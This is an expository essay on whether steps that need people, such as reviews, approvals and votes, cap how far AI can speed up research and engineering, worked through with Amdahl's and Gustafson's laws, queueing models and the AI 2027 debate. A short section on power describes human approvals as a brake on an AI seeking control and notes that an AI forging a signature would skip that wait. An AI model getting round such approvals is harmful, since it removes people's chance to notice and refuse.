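# Human steps as a limit on AI speedup: the arguments from Amdahl and Baumol

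## The argument that human steps limit AI's speedup

Many processes that AI speeds up still include steps that people carry out. According to the argument from human steps, those steps limit how much faster the whole process can become. Suppose a company needs four days to write a software change and one more day for an engineer to review and approve it. If an AI system writes the code in a few minutes, the company can release the change after about one day instead of five. The speedup, meaning the old completion time divided by the new one, is almost five. Writing the code in a second would barely increase the speedup, which cannot exceed five as long as the engineer's review takes a day.

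The idea that slow steps limit overall speedup predates modern AI. In computing, Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup of a program when only part of it gets faster. In economics, Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) described how activities whose productivity hardly rises come to slow growth in the rest of the economy, an effect now called the cost disease. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* applies the same reasoning to organisations, where "overall pace is capped by the parts that haven't sped up".

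### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Reaching the goal takes several steps, all of them necessary.
2. At least one of them is a human step: people perform it, or it depends on how people respond, so it runs at human speed.
3. The human steps lie on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another.
4. The human steps do not get faster when AI does.
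5. Therefore the process can never take less time than the human steps on its critical path, and its speedup has a ceiling.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it leaves open how much speedup is possible. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online exchange about AI research, works through a case with 200 activities, ten of which AI hardly improves. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can go at most 100 times faster. That would still be an enormous speedup, so someone can accept the argument and expect very rapid change. The exchange answers the question in its title by noting that great strength at 150 activities does not make up for weakness at ten, since the work needs all of them.

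### Latency and throughput

Renewing a passport shows what the terms mean. Suppose the applicant needs one day to fill in the form and two days to get a photograph, and can do both at once. An officer then examines the application for five days, and the office takes two more to print and post the passport. The examination is a serial step because it cannot start until the form and the photograph have arrived. The critical path is the photograph, the examination, and the printing and posting. It takes nine days, which is the latency, the time one application takes from start to finish.

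An instant form would not shorten the wait, because the photograph takes two days anyway. An instant photograph would save only one day, because the form would still take a day. If every step except the examination were instant, the applicant would still wait five days.

Throughput is the number of passports the office finishes per week, and the office can raise it by hiring. Ten officers who each handle one application at a time finish ten examinations every five days. A hundred officers finish a hundred, but every applicant still waits nine days. If there were a backlog, the new officers would also shorten the wait, but not to less than nine days. Hiring can therefore raise the output rate tenfold without reducing the completion time. People who make claims about AI speedups often don't say which of the two they mean.

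In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) discusses AI that writes designs for computer chips, and notes that a faster generator may save no time if its output was already waiting for a mandatory review. It can even reduce the number of accepted changes when it produces more candidate designs than engineers and testing tools can check.

Being serial and being human are also separate properties of a step. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) deals with inherently serial problems, such as some simulations of physical systems, whose steps must be done in order however much parallel hardware is available. These problems involve no human steps, and a faster processor would still help. Human steps can run in parallel, as when a country's voters make up their minds at the same time.

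### Where the replies attack

People who expect very large speedups from running many copies of an AI (instances) at once dispute premise 3. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. While the engineer in the first example reads one change, other instances could build the next three on the assumption that it will pass. The reading then delays the rest of the project only if the engineer rejects the change and the later work has to start again. This reply is weakest when the next step depends on a human decision that nobody can predict.

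Taking people out of the process denies premise 2. A dispute over *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development, concerned this move. In the forecast behind the scenario, AI multiplies the rate of AI research by 5 at first, later by 25 and 250, and finally by 2,000. Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objected that such figures require AI to speed up nearly every activity in the process, down to the details. Commenters replied that the scenario's milestones already include this, since its "superhuman AI researcher" has to beat people at any task that would otherwise hold up the work. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted the point and withdrew the objection for the period after each milestone. This seems logically right, since human steps can't limit a process that has none. But the disagreement remains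 for the period before each milestone, because a milestone that includes more may take longer to reach, and slow activities still limit the speedup until then.

Premise 4 fails if people stay in the process but need less time for their part. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model of this. A task consists of *E* decisions, and a person directing an AI spends effort in four ways: specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors and splitting the task into pieces. The total is

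*H* = (ν + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*_d) × *E*

Here ν is the share of decisions where the AI cannot predict what the person wants, and the three *c* terms are the human effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and splitting. An AI can lower ν by guessing intentions better, and lower the checking term by reliably checking its own work. Either improvement can greatly reduce the human effort, but in the model, doubling the size of a task still doubles that effort until all four terms reach zero.

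That last result follows almost directly from the assumptions, as Liang acknowledges. If the AI learned from the person during the task, so that unpredictable decisions became steadily rarer, the human time spent specifying the task could grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. The model also counts hours of human effort rather than elapsed days, and an hour of checking delays the result only if it lies on the critical path.

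Premise 1 also rests on an unstated assumption, that the list of steps stays the same. The *AI 2027* forecast describes an AI that chooses experiments superbly but does nothing to speed up running them, which takes half of researchers' time. Research can still go more than twice as fast if the choices are good enough, because researchers learn more from each experiment and need fewer of them. Newman answered that research consists of many different activities, and that good choices in one will not make up for slowness in all the others. How often better planning lets researchers skip a slow step probably varies a lot between fields.

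### Four reasons why a step needs people

Whether any of these replies succeeds depends on why the person is there in the first place. Four reasons are worth keeping apart.

| Type of human step | Why it needs a person | Example | What would remove the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | No machine does the task as well or as cheaply | Moving fluids between test tubes | A better or cheaper machine |
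| Judgement | Someone has to decide what is wanted, or whether the result is good | Reading AI-written code for errors | AI judgement that people have reason to rely on |
| Authority | A rule or custom reserves the decision for a person | An ethics board's approval | A change in the rule, or someone who ignores it |
| Response | What people do or feel is itself the result | A vote, or trust | A change in what people want |

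*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, gives an example with two human steps. In the example, research consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. AI makes the summaries instant, but people still have to pipette and wait for a review board. If a robot took over the pipetting, the experiment would be no worse, much as the buyer of an air conditioner, in Baumol's example, does not care how much labour went into it. But an AI might weigh the ethics of a study faster and better than the board's members and still be unable to grant the approval that the rules require.

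The same person often has both judgement and authority, like an engineer who reviews code and approves it. Wang's proposal for chip design separates the two. A change needs up-to-date evidence that it meets each requirement, as well as the approvals the project's owners require. An AI may suggest a change to the requirements but may not approve one. Under this arrangement, perfect automatic checking would remove almost all of the judgement, but the approvals would still be needed.

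Approval could take no longer than a signature. But *The Final Bottleneck*, a blog post about software review, argues that if machines cannot be accountable, people must be able to understand what the machines produce. On that view, the person with authority must also exercise some judgment, which takes longer. Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, lists several reasons people think a human should decide. One is that only a human can bear responsibility. Another is solidarity, the idea that someone who faces a judge should face a fellow human.

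Response steps are the hardest to speed up, because replacing the person with a machine would change the result. Baumol came close to this category with activities in which "the labor is itself the end product". A half-hour horn quintet takes five players half an hour, and nobody wants it played faster. Susskind adds empathy, such as when a dying person wants someone to feel their suffering as well as help them die well. Anthropic's examples are an election, which cannot be held sooner than the constitution allows, and a friendship, which nobody can form in a weekend. The election's date is a matter of authority, and a legislature could move it, but the vote itself is a response.

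None of the four is permanent. Machines take over work, and people come to rely on tools they once checked line by line. Susskind doubts that patients will always prefer a human doctor's diagnosis no matter how good the AI's becomes, and thinks that moral objections to automation will weaken where they depend partly on results. So premises 2 and 4 are claims about a particular period, and could stop being true of a given hospital within twenty years.

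### Limits that would remain without people

If fast machines replaced every person in a process, any remaining delay would come from limits other than human speed. Cells would still take time to divide, power stations would still take time to build, and large training runs would still need chips. Amodei's list of such limits includes the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, and physical laws. "Constraints from humans" is a separate item that covers limits such as legal requirements for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.

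Human steps are not always easy to separate from the speed of the outside world. Amodei counts communication with people under the latter, though by the definition used here it is a human step. In a drug trial, recruiting patients, obtaining their consent and waiting for the regulator are human steps. The months in which the drug acts on a patient's body are an experiment, because nobody's work or decision sets their length. Liang's model covers only the effort of thinking and leaves out both kinds of waiting, so it understates how long people stay involved in fields like medicine.

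The distinction between the two kinds of limit matters because removing people speeds up progress only until another limit takes over. Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI systems build their own successors, people play a much smaller part, and the supply of computing power largely sets the pace. Newman came to a similar worry about computing power and data after giving up the objection from Amdahl's law. A human step can also be present without limiting the pace. If a training run takes a month and a reviewer needs one day of that month to examine the plans for the next run, the review adds no delay, and a company that dropped it would go no faster.

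### Why the question matters for power

An AI system, or a group of people using one, might plan in hours what used to take years, but still need officials to sign off, workers to build and the public to go along. Each of those steps would give others time to notice and refuse. If the argument from human steps holds for the pursuit of power, a large lead in AI turns into control over other people only slowly. Otherwise, the remaining limits are things like chips, factories and energy, which don't protect anyone's right to object.

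The type of step matters here. An approval delays only those who respect it or whom others can force to respect it. An AI that forged the signature, or a government that abolished the board that grants approval, would not have to wait. Amodei's constraints from humans apply to an aligned AI, meaning one that shares its makers' aims and would not want to break laws or harm people. His essay treats the unaligned case as a matter of risk and sets it aside.

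## Amdahl's law and the arithmetic of human steps

Amdahl's law makes the argument from human steps quantitative. The law comes from a dispute about computers, and applying it to people requires extra assumptions.

### What Amdahl argued in 1967

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, was answering engineers who thought that single computers had reached their limits and that only connecting many of them would bring large advances. Amdahl (1967) called them "prophets" and noted that they had held this view for over a decade. Some wanted general-purpose computers with linked memories, while others wanted specialised machines in which a few instruction streams controlled a grid of processors. The textbook account *Historical Perspective* gives the Illiac IV as an early example of a machine with one control unit for many processors, and finds no lasting successes among machines of that type.

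Amdahl's main evidence concerned housekeeping, the instructions a computer spends on managing data. Housekeeping had made up about 40% of executed instructions for ten years. Amdahl thought that a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve this share, but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. Amdahl concluded that it would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. If housekeeping is cut from 40 to 20 of every 100 units of time and everything else becomes instant, the speedup is five. If it is cut to a third, or about 13 units, the speedup is seven and a half.

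Real physics problems reduce the gain from parallel machines further, because they have irregular boundaries and effects that spread at different speeds. Amdahl estimated that such irregularities would cut a parallel machine's performance by a factor of roughly three to ten. He thought the most likely case was 25% housekeeping plus another 10% of operations that had to run in sequence, which would limit the speedup to just under threefold.

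But Amdahl thought the sequential part could still be made faster, and much of the paper argues for building a single faster computer. A rule of thumb at the time was that twice the hardware in one machine gave four times the performance. Two processors sharing a memory needed 2.2 times the hardware and gave only 1.8 times the performance. Amdahl admitted that it was hard to foresee how engineers would overcome the next bottleneck, but pointed out that they had overcome the earlier ones.

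### The formula

The 1967 paper contains no equations. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern version. Let the original process take one unit of time, and suppose that a share *f* of it becomes *s* times faster while the rest stays the same. The new time is (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*, so the speedup is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, *f*/*s* approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *f*). Here 1 − *f* is the serial fraction, the share of the original time spent on steps that are not accelerated.

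| Serial fraction | Speedup if the rest is 10 times faster | Speedup if the rest is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If serial steps take half of the original time, making the rest ten times faster achieves most of the possible speedup. If they take 1%, making the rest a hundred times faster achieves only about half of the possible speedup.

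Most processes have several parts that speed up by different amounts. If part *i* takes a share *f*ᵢ of the original time and becomes *s*ᵢ times faster, then

*S* = 1 / Σ(*f*ᵢ / *s*ᵢ)

The shares add up to 1. A part that stays the same has *s* = 1, and a part that gets slower has *s* below 1. The result is a weighted harmonic mean, a kind of average in which low values count heavily. (Economists' models of tasks that cannot replace one another contain it as a special case.)

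The formula also shows how much speeding up the serial part can help. Hill and Marty consider a program that is 99% parallel, running on a chip with room for 1,024 small processor cores. With 1,024 small cores, the program runs at most 91 times faster than on one. If the designers merge some of them into a single large core that runs the serial 1% faster, the figure rises to 531. Hill and Marty assume that merging is wasteful, so that a core made from nine small ones is only three times as fast as one, but it still helps because the rest of the chip sits idle during the serial part. For the same reason, a company might sensibly pay a lot for slightly faster reviewers if a thousand AI instances would otherwise wait for them.

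### A 100-day example

Suppose an engineering firm takes 100 days to produce a flood-protection plan for a town. Its staff first spend 60 days on drafting and analysis, then senior engineers review the plan for 25 days, and then the firm waits 15 days for the town council's approval. The firm starts by using AI to make the drafting and analysis 50 times faster, and later does the same for the review.

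| | Drafting and analysis | Review | Approval | Total | Speedup | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 60 days | 25 days | 15 days | 100 days | | |
| Faster drafting | 1.2 days | 25 days | 15 days | 41.2 days | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Faster drafting and review | 1.2 days | 0.5 days | 15 days | 16.7 days | 6.0 | 6.7 |

Faster review raises the ceiling from 2.5 to 6.7, but a ceiling remains as long as the council needs its 15 days.

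After the first change, review and approval take up 97% of the time, compared with 40% before. Better AI for drafting would now save little more time. Drafting at 1,000 times the original speed instead of 50 would save just over one more day, while cutting the senior engineers' review from 25 days to 20 would save five.

### The limit is a sum

The ceiling on speedup depends on the sum of all the unaccelerated time on the critical path. People often put the law as "a process is only as fast as its slowest step", which makes the limit on completion time look looser than it is. The slowest step left after the first change is the 25-day review, which alone would allow a speedup of four, but the approval also takes time, so the actual ceiling is 2.5. Forty one-day sign-offs in a row would produce the same ceiling, though none of them would look like a bottleneck.

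The slowest-step wording does fit throughput. Suppose the firm has one team for drafting and one for review, and that both teams and the council handle one plan at a time. Before AI, the firm can finish a plan every 60 days, because drafting is the slowest step. With faster drafting and review, it can finish one every 15 days. Its output rate is four times higher, while each plan takes a sixth as long from start to finish.

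### What the law assumes

The calculation assumes a fixed task, a fixed list of steps, and a known time for each step. Any of these assumptions can fail when people are involved, and the errors can make the estimated speedup too high or too low.

A task often grows when part of it becomes faster. If the town asks for a plan twice as long because drafting now takes almost no time, and the review takes twice as long too, the process takes 67.4 days and the speedup falls to 1.5. People can also want a faster machine precisely so that they can take on larger tasks. According to a note printed with the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, the serial share can become negligible on larger problems, which is the idea behind Gustafson's law.

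The steps can also change. If the senior engineers used to accept every draft but now reject one AI draft in three, the plan goes through an average of one and a half rounds of drafting and review, and takes 54.3 days instead of 41.2. Wang describes a similar problem in chip design, where changing a single line can force engineers to repeat nearly all their earlier checks. A large rewrite might leave most of those checks valid, so the size of a change is a poor guide to how much review it needs.

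A faster worker may also find a way to avoid the slow steps. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* compared this to flight. People built aeroplanes far heavier than any bird without waiting millions of years for evolution, because they used only methods that worked within years. In the same way, an AI might make do with experiments on very small models. Newman replied that these AI systems would still have many weaknesses and might not be good at planning around them.

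The time shares are hard to know in advance. Amdahl could rely on a decade of counts of computer instructions, but few organisations have comparable data on their staff. A 25-day review might consist of three days of reading and 22 days in a queue, so better scheduling could shorten it without any AI. Wang cites a chip-design software supplier that reported gains of up to 50 times in one selected stage of design, and warns that this does not measure the time needed to deliver a chip. If that stage took a fifth of the total time, a 50-fold gain would make the whole project only about 1.2 times faster.

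Newman knew of no public list of all the activities involved in AI research. *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* discusses a study by the research organisation Epoch, which Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast, had recommended. According to Newman, the study covers planning, running and analysing experiments, but leaves out work such as creating data sets and building simulated environments for training. Lifland thought the missing detail mattered less than Newman did, because Lifland expected AI to improve more evenly across activities.

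### The dispute over AI 2027

Small errors in the shares matter most for very large speedups. The *AI 2027* forecast ends with a multiplier of 2,000, which Newman found hard to believe. At that multiplier, a 100-day process would take 72 minutes, including every review and signature.

The forecast starts from the time people would need without AI's help or additional computing power. Its median estimate is 3.4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. A superintelligent AI researcher would take another 19 years, and an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task another 95. The forecast then shortens these times according to how much AI speeds up the work, which is by a factor of 5 at the start of the first stage, 25 at the start of the second and 250 at the start of the third. Dividing each time by its starting factor gives about eight, nine and five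 months.

Newman's point about slow activities covered experiments and also the work people do to clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and try models out informally. Progress in a field like law may also require that field's own experts. In Newman's experience, Amdahl's law often starts to matter at speedups as small as twofold. If even 1% of the work in the forecast's last stage stayed at human speed, that stage would take about 16 months instead of five.

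The commenters replied that each milestone already includes the task that is hardest to automate. That reply works less well for the superhuman coder, because this milestone covers only engineering. If the steps in research stay the same, such an AI can speed up research fivefold only if non-engineering work takes at most 20% of the original time, or if the AI helps with some of that work too. A commenter who defended the forecast agreed that the objection applies at this stage, but doubted that it would change the overall result much.

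The participants also argued about whether the law is symmetric. If some activities hold AI back, others may hold people back, and an AI that is good at those could progress faster than expected. One commenter imagined 200 activities, of which 199 would take people a year each and one would take a century. An AI that took twice as long on some of the short ones, but was 100 times faster at the long one, could finish in two years instead of 100. This is correct if the activities run in parallel. If they run one after another, people need 299 years, and an AI that takes twice as long on all 199 short activities needs 399. The reply was that no single activity dominates AI research in this way.

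A comment on the follow-up post imagined an AI company with fewer and less able researchers who also worked 100 times more slowly. The commenter argued that such a company would surely fall far behind, so by symmetry the opposite changes should produce a very large speedup. The formula shows why this doesn't have to follow. Suppose researchers' own work takes half of a project's time and waiting for computers takes the other half. If the researchers become 100 times slower, the project takes about 50 times as long. If they become 100 times faster, it goes only about twice as fast. Slowing any activity can add unlimited time to a project, but speeding it up can save at most the time it originally took. The commenter accepted that the effects might not be symmetric, but doubted that the difference would be large.

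The strongest answer to Newman was that AI might do the activities that set the limit 30 times faster than people, even if it did them no better. If those activities made up 1% of the work, the maximum speedup would rise from 100 times to 3,000 times. Newman replied that for some time AI will do certain activities too badly for its speed to matter. If AI systems choose experiments poorly, people will still have to choose them, however many copies of the AI are running.

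### The novelty bottleneck

Liang tries to explain where the human share comes from. In the novelty bottleneck model, the share of unpredictable decisions, ν, plays the role of Amdahl's serial fraction. The model makes five assumptions:

- Each decision is roughly independent of the others.
- A decision is either wholly novel or wholly routine.
- People have to inspect the AI's output to check it.
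- People know what they want before the work starts.
- The AI does not learn during the task.

Liang discusses what happens when each one fails. One general instruction can settle many decisions, and automatic tests can replace much of the checking. AI may also guess some novel decisions correctly, which reduces human effort, though the remaining effort still grows with the task. When people do not know what they want, they may have to stay more involved. Liang's example is a client who requests an app that earns $100,000 a year. The client may not realize until they see a proposal that they would reject an app that is legally doubtful or that collapses after six months.

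If all five assumptions hold, even 1% of novel decisions is enough to keep human effort growing in proportion to the task.

Liang ran simulations with up to 5,000 decisions per task. When 30% of the decisions were novel, a person spent 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. With a more accurate AI that corrected most of its own errors, the person's effort fell to 0.36 units per decision. In both cases, total effort grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of decisions.

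The simulations illustrate the model but do not test it, and Liang also says they don't "prove" it. Each simulated decision has the same fixed chances of being novel or going wrong, so the total must grow in proportion to the number of decisions. Multiplying out the probabilities gives the same averages. Of the remaining 0.36 units, 0.30 are specification because Liang kept the share of novel decisions at 30% for the better AI. The important question is whether that share falls as AI improves, and only observations of real work can answer it.

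Liang also models how long teams take to finish their work. More people can divide the work, but they have to coordinate and combine what their AI systems produce. In an example with 5,000 decisions, AI that makes each person ten times as productive reduces the best team size from 100 people to 18. The shortest completion time falls only from 100 units to 55, a speedup of 1.8.

Much of that shortfall comes from Liang's assumption that combining people's output takes no work for teams without AI, but takes more work as output grows for teams with it. If it took no work for either, the speedup would be 3.2. It seems plausible that more output takes more work to combine, but Liang chose the size of that effect rather than measuring it.

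Liang uses Amdahl's law to explain Amodei's prediction that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. Liang assumes that 90% of scientific work is routine and that the other 10% is a chain of insights, each depending on the last. If AI speeds up only the routine work, the overall speedup can't exceed tenfold, so a century of progress would take at least ten years. These assumed figures therefore fit only the slow end of the prediction, since five years would require the chain of insights to take up at most 5% of the time.

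Liang concludes that AI will be very good at using existing knowledge but "mediocre at pushing the frontier", except possibly in fields where machines can check the results. Mathematics has since provided an example. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was first 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

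The proof was new, but the goal was clear from the start, and nobody had to check millions of lines by hand. In Liang's terms, ν can be close to zero even for a major discovery, because ν measures how well an AI can predict what people want. Liang nevertheless assigns frontier research a ν close to 1. That may be right where researchers have to decide along the way what counts as a good result, but a problem does not depend on human steps just because it is new.

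## Whether many parallel AI instances get round a human step

A company that can run one AI instance can often afford to run thousands. While a person works on a human step, the instances could start more projects, make separate attempts at the same goal, or continue the project by guessing what the person will decide. The time saved depends largely on whether the instances need the same person's attention.

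### More work in the same time

The builders of parallel computers answered Amdahl in a similar way. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported tests of a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. On three engineering problems, including the stress in a beam, the machine reached speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. The programs had serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's law gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

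Gustafson's explanation was that people rarely run the same problem on a bigger machine. They choose a finer grid or simulate more steps, so the program still runs for about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the work grows with the problem, while serial parts such as loading the program stay roughly the same. Suppose the parallel machine spends a share *s* of its time on serial work and a share *p* on parallel work, and has *N* processors. A single processor would need *s* + *p* × *N* units of time for what the parallel machine does in one unit. The scaled speedup, which Gustafson credits to E. Barsis at Sandia, is therefore

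*S* = *s* + *p* × *N* = *N* + (1 − *N*) × *s*

Lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU define a scaled speedup of *x* as *x* times the work in the same time. With 1,024 processors and a serial share of 0.4%, the scaled speedup is about 1,020.

Shi (1996) argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical, and the arithmetic supports this. On the enlarged problem, a single processor would spend 0.004 of its 1,020 units of time on serial work, or about 0.0004%. For that serial fraction, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,020. Gustafson's results are therefore consistent with Amdahl's law, but they measure something different, which is how much a machine can do in a fixed time.

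In the 100-day example, the firm could use its 50-fold faster drafting to do 50 times as much analysis in the original 60 days. If the review and approval together still took 40 days, the scaled speedup would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 50, or about 30. The town would get a far more thorough plan on the same day as before. But the senior engineers would probably need longer to review a bigger plan, whereas the time a computer needs to load a program doesn't grow with the amount of work. Gustafson's law therefore applies to human steps only when they don't take longer as the work grows, as when a council votes on a two-page summary.

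The firm might prefer to produce more plans. A reviewer who handles one plan at a time finishes one every 25 days, no matter how many AI instances are drafting. If the firm used to finish each plan before starting the next, its output rate rises at most fourfold. If its drafters and its reviewer already worked on different plans at the same time, the rate rises by a factor of only 2.4, from one plan every 60 days. Either way, each plan takes at least 41.2 days.

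Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expects researchers to run several projects at once, with AI agents keeping them briefed on each. Kwa thinks they will stop adding projects when switching between them becomes too burdensome, and will then put the extra effort into making each project slightly better.

### Shared human attention

The figure of 41.2 days assumes that the reviewer is free when a draft arrives. If drafts arrive at random, some of them have to wait, and the waits grow steeply as the reviewer gets busier. In the standard model of a queue with one server, a case spends an average time of

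*T* = 1 / (μ − λ)

in the queue and in review together. Here μ is the number of cases per day the reviewer could finish if always busy, and λ is the number that arrive per day. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently of one another and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. For a reviewer who needs 25 days on average, μ is 0.04.

| Share of the reviewer's time in use | One new draft every | Average time in queue and review |
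| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 days | 50 days |
| 80% | 31 days | 125 days |
| 90% | 28 days | 250 days |
| 95% | 26 days | 500 days |

Before AI, a drafting team that needed 60 days per plan could fill at most 42% of the reviewer's time. With AI, the firm can easily fill 90%. A plan would then take about 266 days from start to approval, even without a queue at the council, so the extra instances would have made each plan take longer than before AI. At 100%, the reviewer's queue would grow without limit.

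The firm can avoid much of this delay by managing its work better. If every review took exactly 25 days, the average at 90% load would fall from 250 days to about 138. If drafts also arrived at regular intervals, no queue would form below full load. The simplest fix is to start a new plan only when the reviewer is nearly free, but managers may find it hard to leave cheap AI instances idle.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general version of this model for work that AI drafts and people check. In one example, a task takes a person an hour by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes only half an hour, but 15% of the time the person misses an error, which later takes them over two hours on average to fix. Average human time per task falls to 51 minutes, but it also becomes less predictable, which lengthens queues. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives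 an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, though the nine minutes of work saved per task almost exactly make up for the longer wait. AI shortens the wait itself only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour.

Their result about capacity seems more important. AI relieves overloaded reviewers only if checking its drafts and repairing its errors takes less human time than doing the tasks by hand. In the example, AI produces drafts almost instantly, but human time per task falls by only 15%, so one person can handle at most 18% more tasks, however many AI instances are available.

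Overload can also change how carefully people check. Bartolucci and Vivo work out what a rational reviewer would do after glancing at a draft and estimating the chance that it contains an error. The reviewer checks the draft properly only if that chance is above

π* = θ / (κ × *K*)

where θ is the cost of delaying everything else in the queue, κ is how quickly checking uncovers errors, and *K* is the cost of a missed error. A longer queue raises θ, and so raises the threshold. In one calculation, they made risky drafts more common, and the threshold rose from 11% to 33%. The reviewer now let through drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of containing an error. Pressure from many AI instances can thus make a human step faster, but by making it less thorough. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers in these examples to illustrate the model, so real reviewers may behave differently.

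### Many attempts at one goal

When nobody knows which approach will work, AI instances can try many at once and stop at the first success. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, studied this strategy for computer programs that make random choices and so take a different time on every run. Suppose each attempt needs a fixed time *x*₀ plus a random wait that averages *w*, and that success is equally likely on every day of the wait. With *n* independent attempts, the expected time to the first success is

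*T* = *x*₀ + *w* / *n*

Compared with a single attempt, the speedup can never exceed 1 + *w*/*x*₀.

In a hypothetical search for a new battery material, each attempt takes a fixed 30 days plus a random wait that averages 300 days. A single attempt therefore takes 330 days on average. With ten attempts in parallel, the first success is expected after 60 days, and with 100, after 33 days. Another 900 attempts would save less than three more days. Running attempts in parallel can remove almost all of the random wait but none of the fixed 30 days, so the speedup cannot exceed 11 times.

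If those 30 days are a safety inspector's tests, a human step limits the speedup, and its place in the process matters a lot. An inspector who tests only the first promising material has 30 days of work. If the inspector must approve every attempt before it can start, 100 attempts require 3,000 days of inspection, and the attempts again have to wait in a queue.

The gain also depends on how the wait varies. A constant chance of success each day favours parallel attempts. If the wait were equally likely to be anything from 200 to 400 days, it would still average 300, but the first of 100 attempts to succeed would take about 232 days in total, a speedup of only 1.4. Truchet and colleagues compared their predicted speedups with real runs on three classic problems. The predictions were very accurate up to 100 processors and off by about 20% at up to 256.

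Those runs were independent, but copies of an AI model tend to fail at the same things. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested how well language models infer their teammates' hidden rules and habits, for example in the cooperative card game Hanabi. When the models had evidence to go on, GPT-5.4-mini misread 32% of teammates and the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11%. If three copies of a model made their mistakes independently, the chance that all three would misread the same teammate would be 3.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.15% for Opus 5.5. The observed rates were 16% and 9%. When one copy of Opus 5.5 was wrong, the other two were also wrong about 80% of the time.

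Using several different models should help, but perhaps less and less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more of their errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a limit on how much information agents can provide when they estimate the same quantity. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then *m* agents provide as much information as *m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1)) independent ones. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, a million agents provide less information than two independent ones.

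Errors matter less in searching for a solution than in estimating a quantity, because only one attempt has to succeed. But if all the copies overlook the only kind of solution that exists, they will all fail.

### Working ahead on a guess

People's answers are often predictable, so an AI can avoid waiting by predicting them. Tom Cunningham of METR proposes that AI agents attach to every report their best guesses about what particular colleagues would say about it, what a survey would find, or how a benchmark would turn out. Kwa expects researchers to use "speculative execution", which includes guessing feedback and starting long experiments before they know whether they will need them.

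Suppose a project has ten rounds. In each round an AI works for one day and then puts a question to a person, who answers after ten days. If the AI waits for every answer, the project takes 110 days. It could instead guess each answer, continue with the next round, and send the next question immediately. A correct guess saves the whole wait. A wrong one costs ten days, because the AI has to go back when the real answer arrives and redo everything that relied on the guess. The project then needs ten days of work, ten days of waiting for the last answer, and an average of ten days for each wrong guess among the other nine. If the AI guesses correctly 80% of the time, the total is

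10 + 10 + 9 × 0.2 × 10 = 38 days

| Share of guesses that are correct | Expected time | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 65 days | 1.7 |
| 80% | 38 days | 2.9 |
| 95% | 24.5 days | 4.5 |
| 100% | 20 days | 5.5 |

This calculation assumes that each guess has the same chance of being correct, whether or not the others were, and that the AI can undo all the work that followed a wrong one. It also assumes that the person still answers every question within ten days when several arrive close together. That is plausible if the questions spend most of that time waiting in an inbox. But if each one needs ten days of reading, ten questions take 100 days of the person's time, and working ahead saves at most nine days.

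Working ahead also gives people more to read. After each wrong guess, the AI has to send corrected versions of the later questions. At 80% accuracy it sends an average of 19 questions instead of ten, although it can withdraw some before anyone has read them.

With more instances, the AI could prepare for every possible answer instead of guessing. If each question has two possible answers, two instances can draft both continuations while the person thinks. This saves only the AI's working time, so a project in which the AI asks one question at a time would still take 101 days. To save the waiting time as well, the AI would have to ask every later question in advance, with a separate version for each combination of earlier answers. Over ten rounds, that comes to 1,023 questions for the person to answer.

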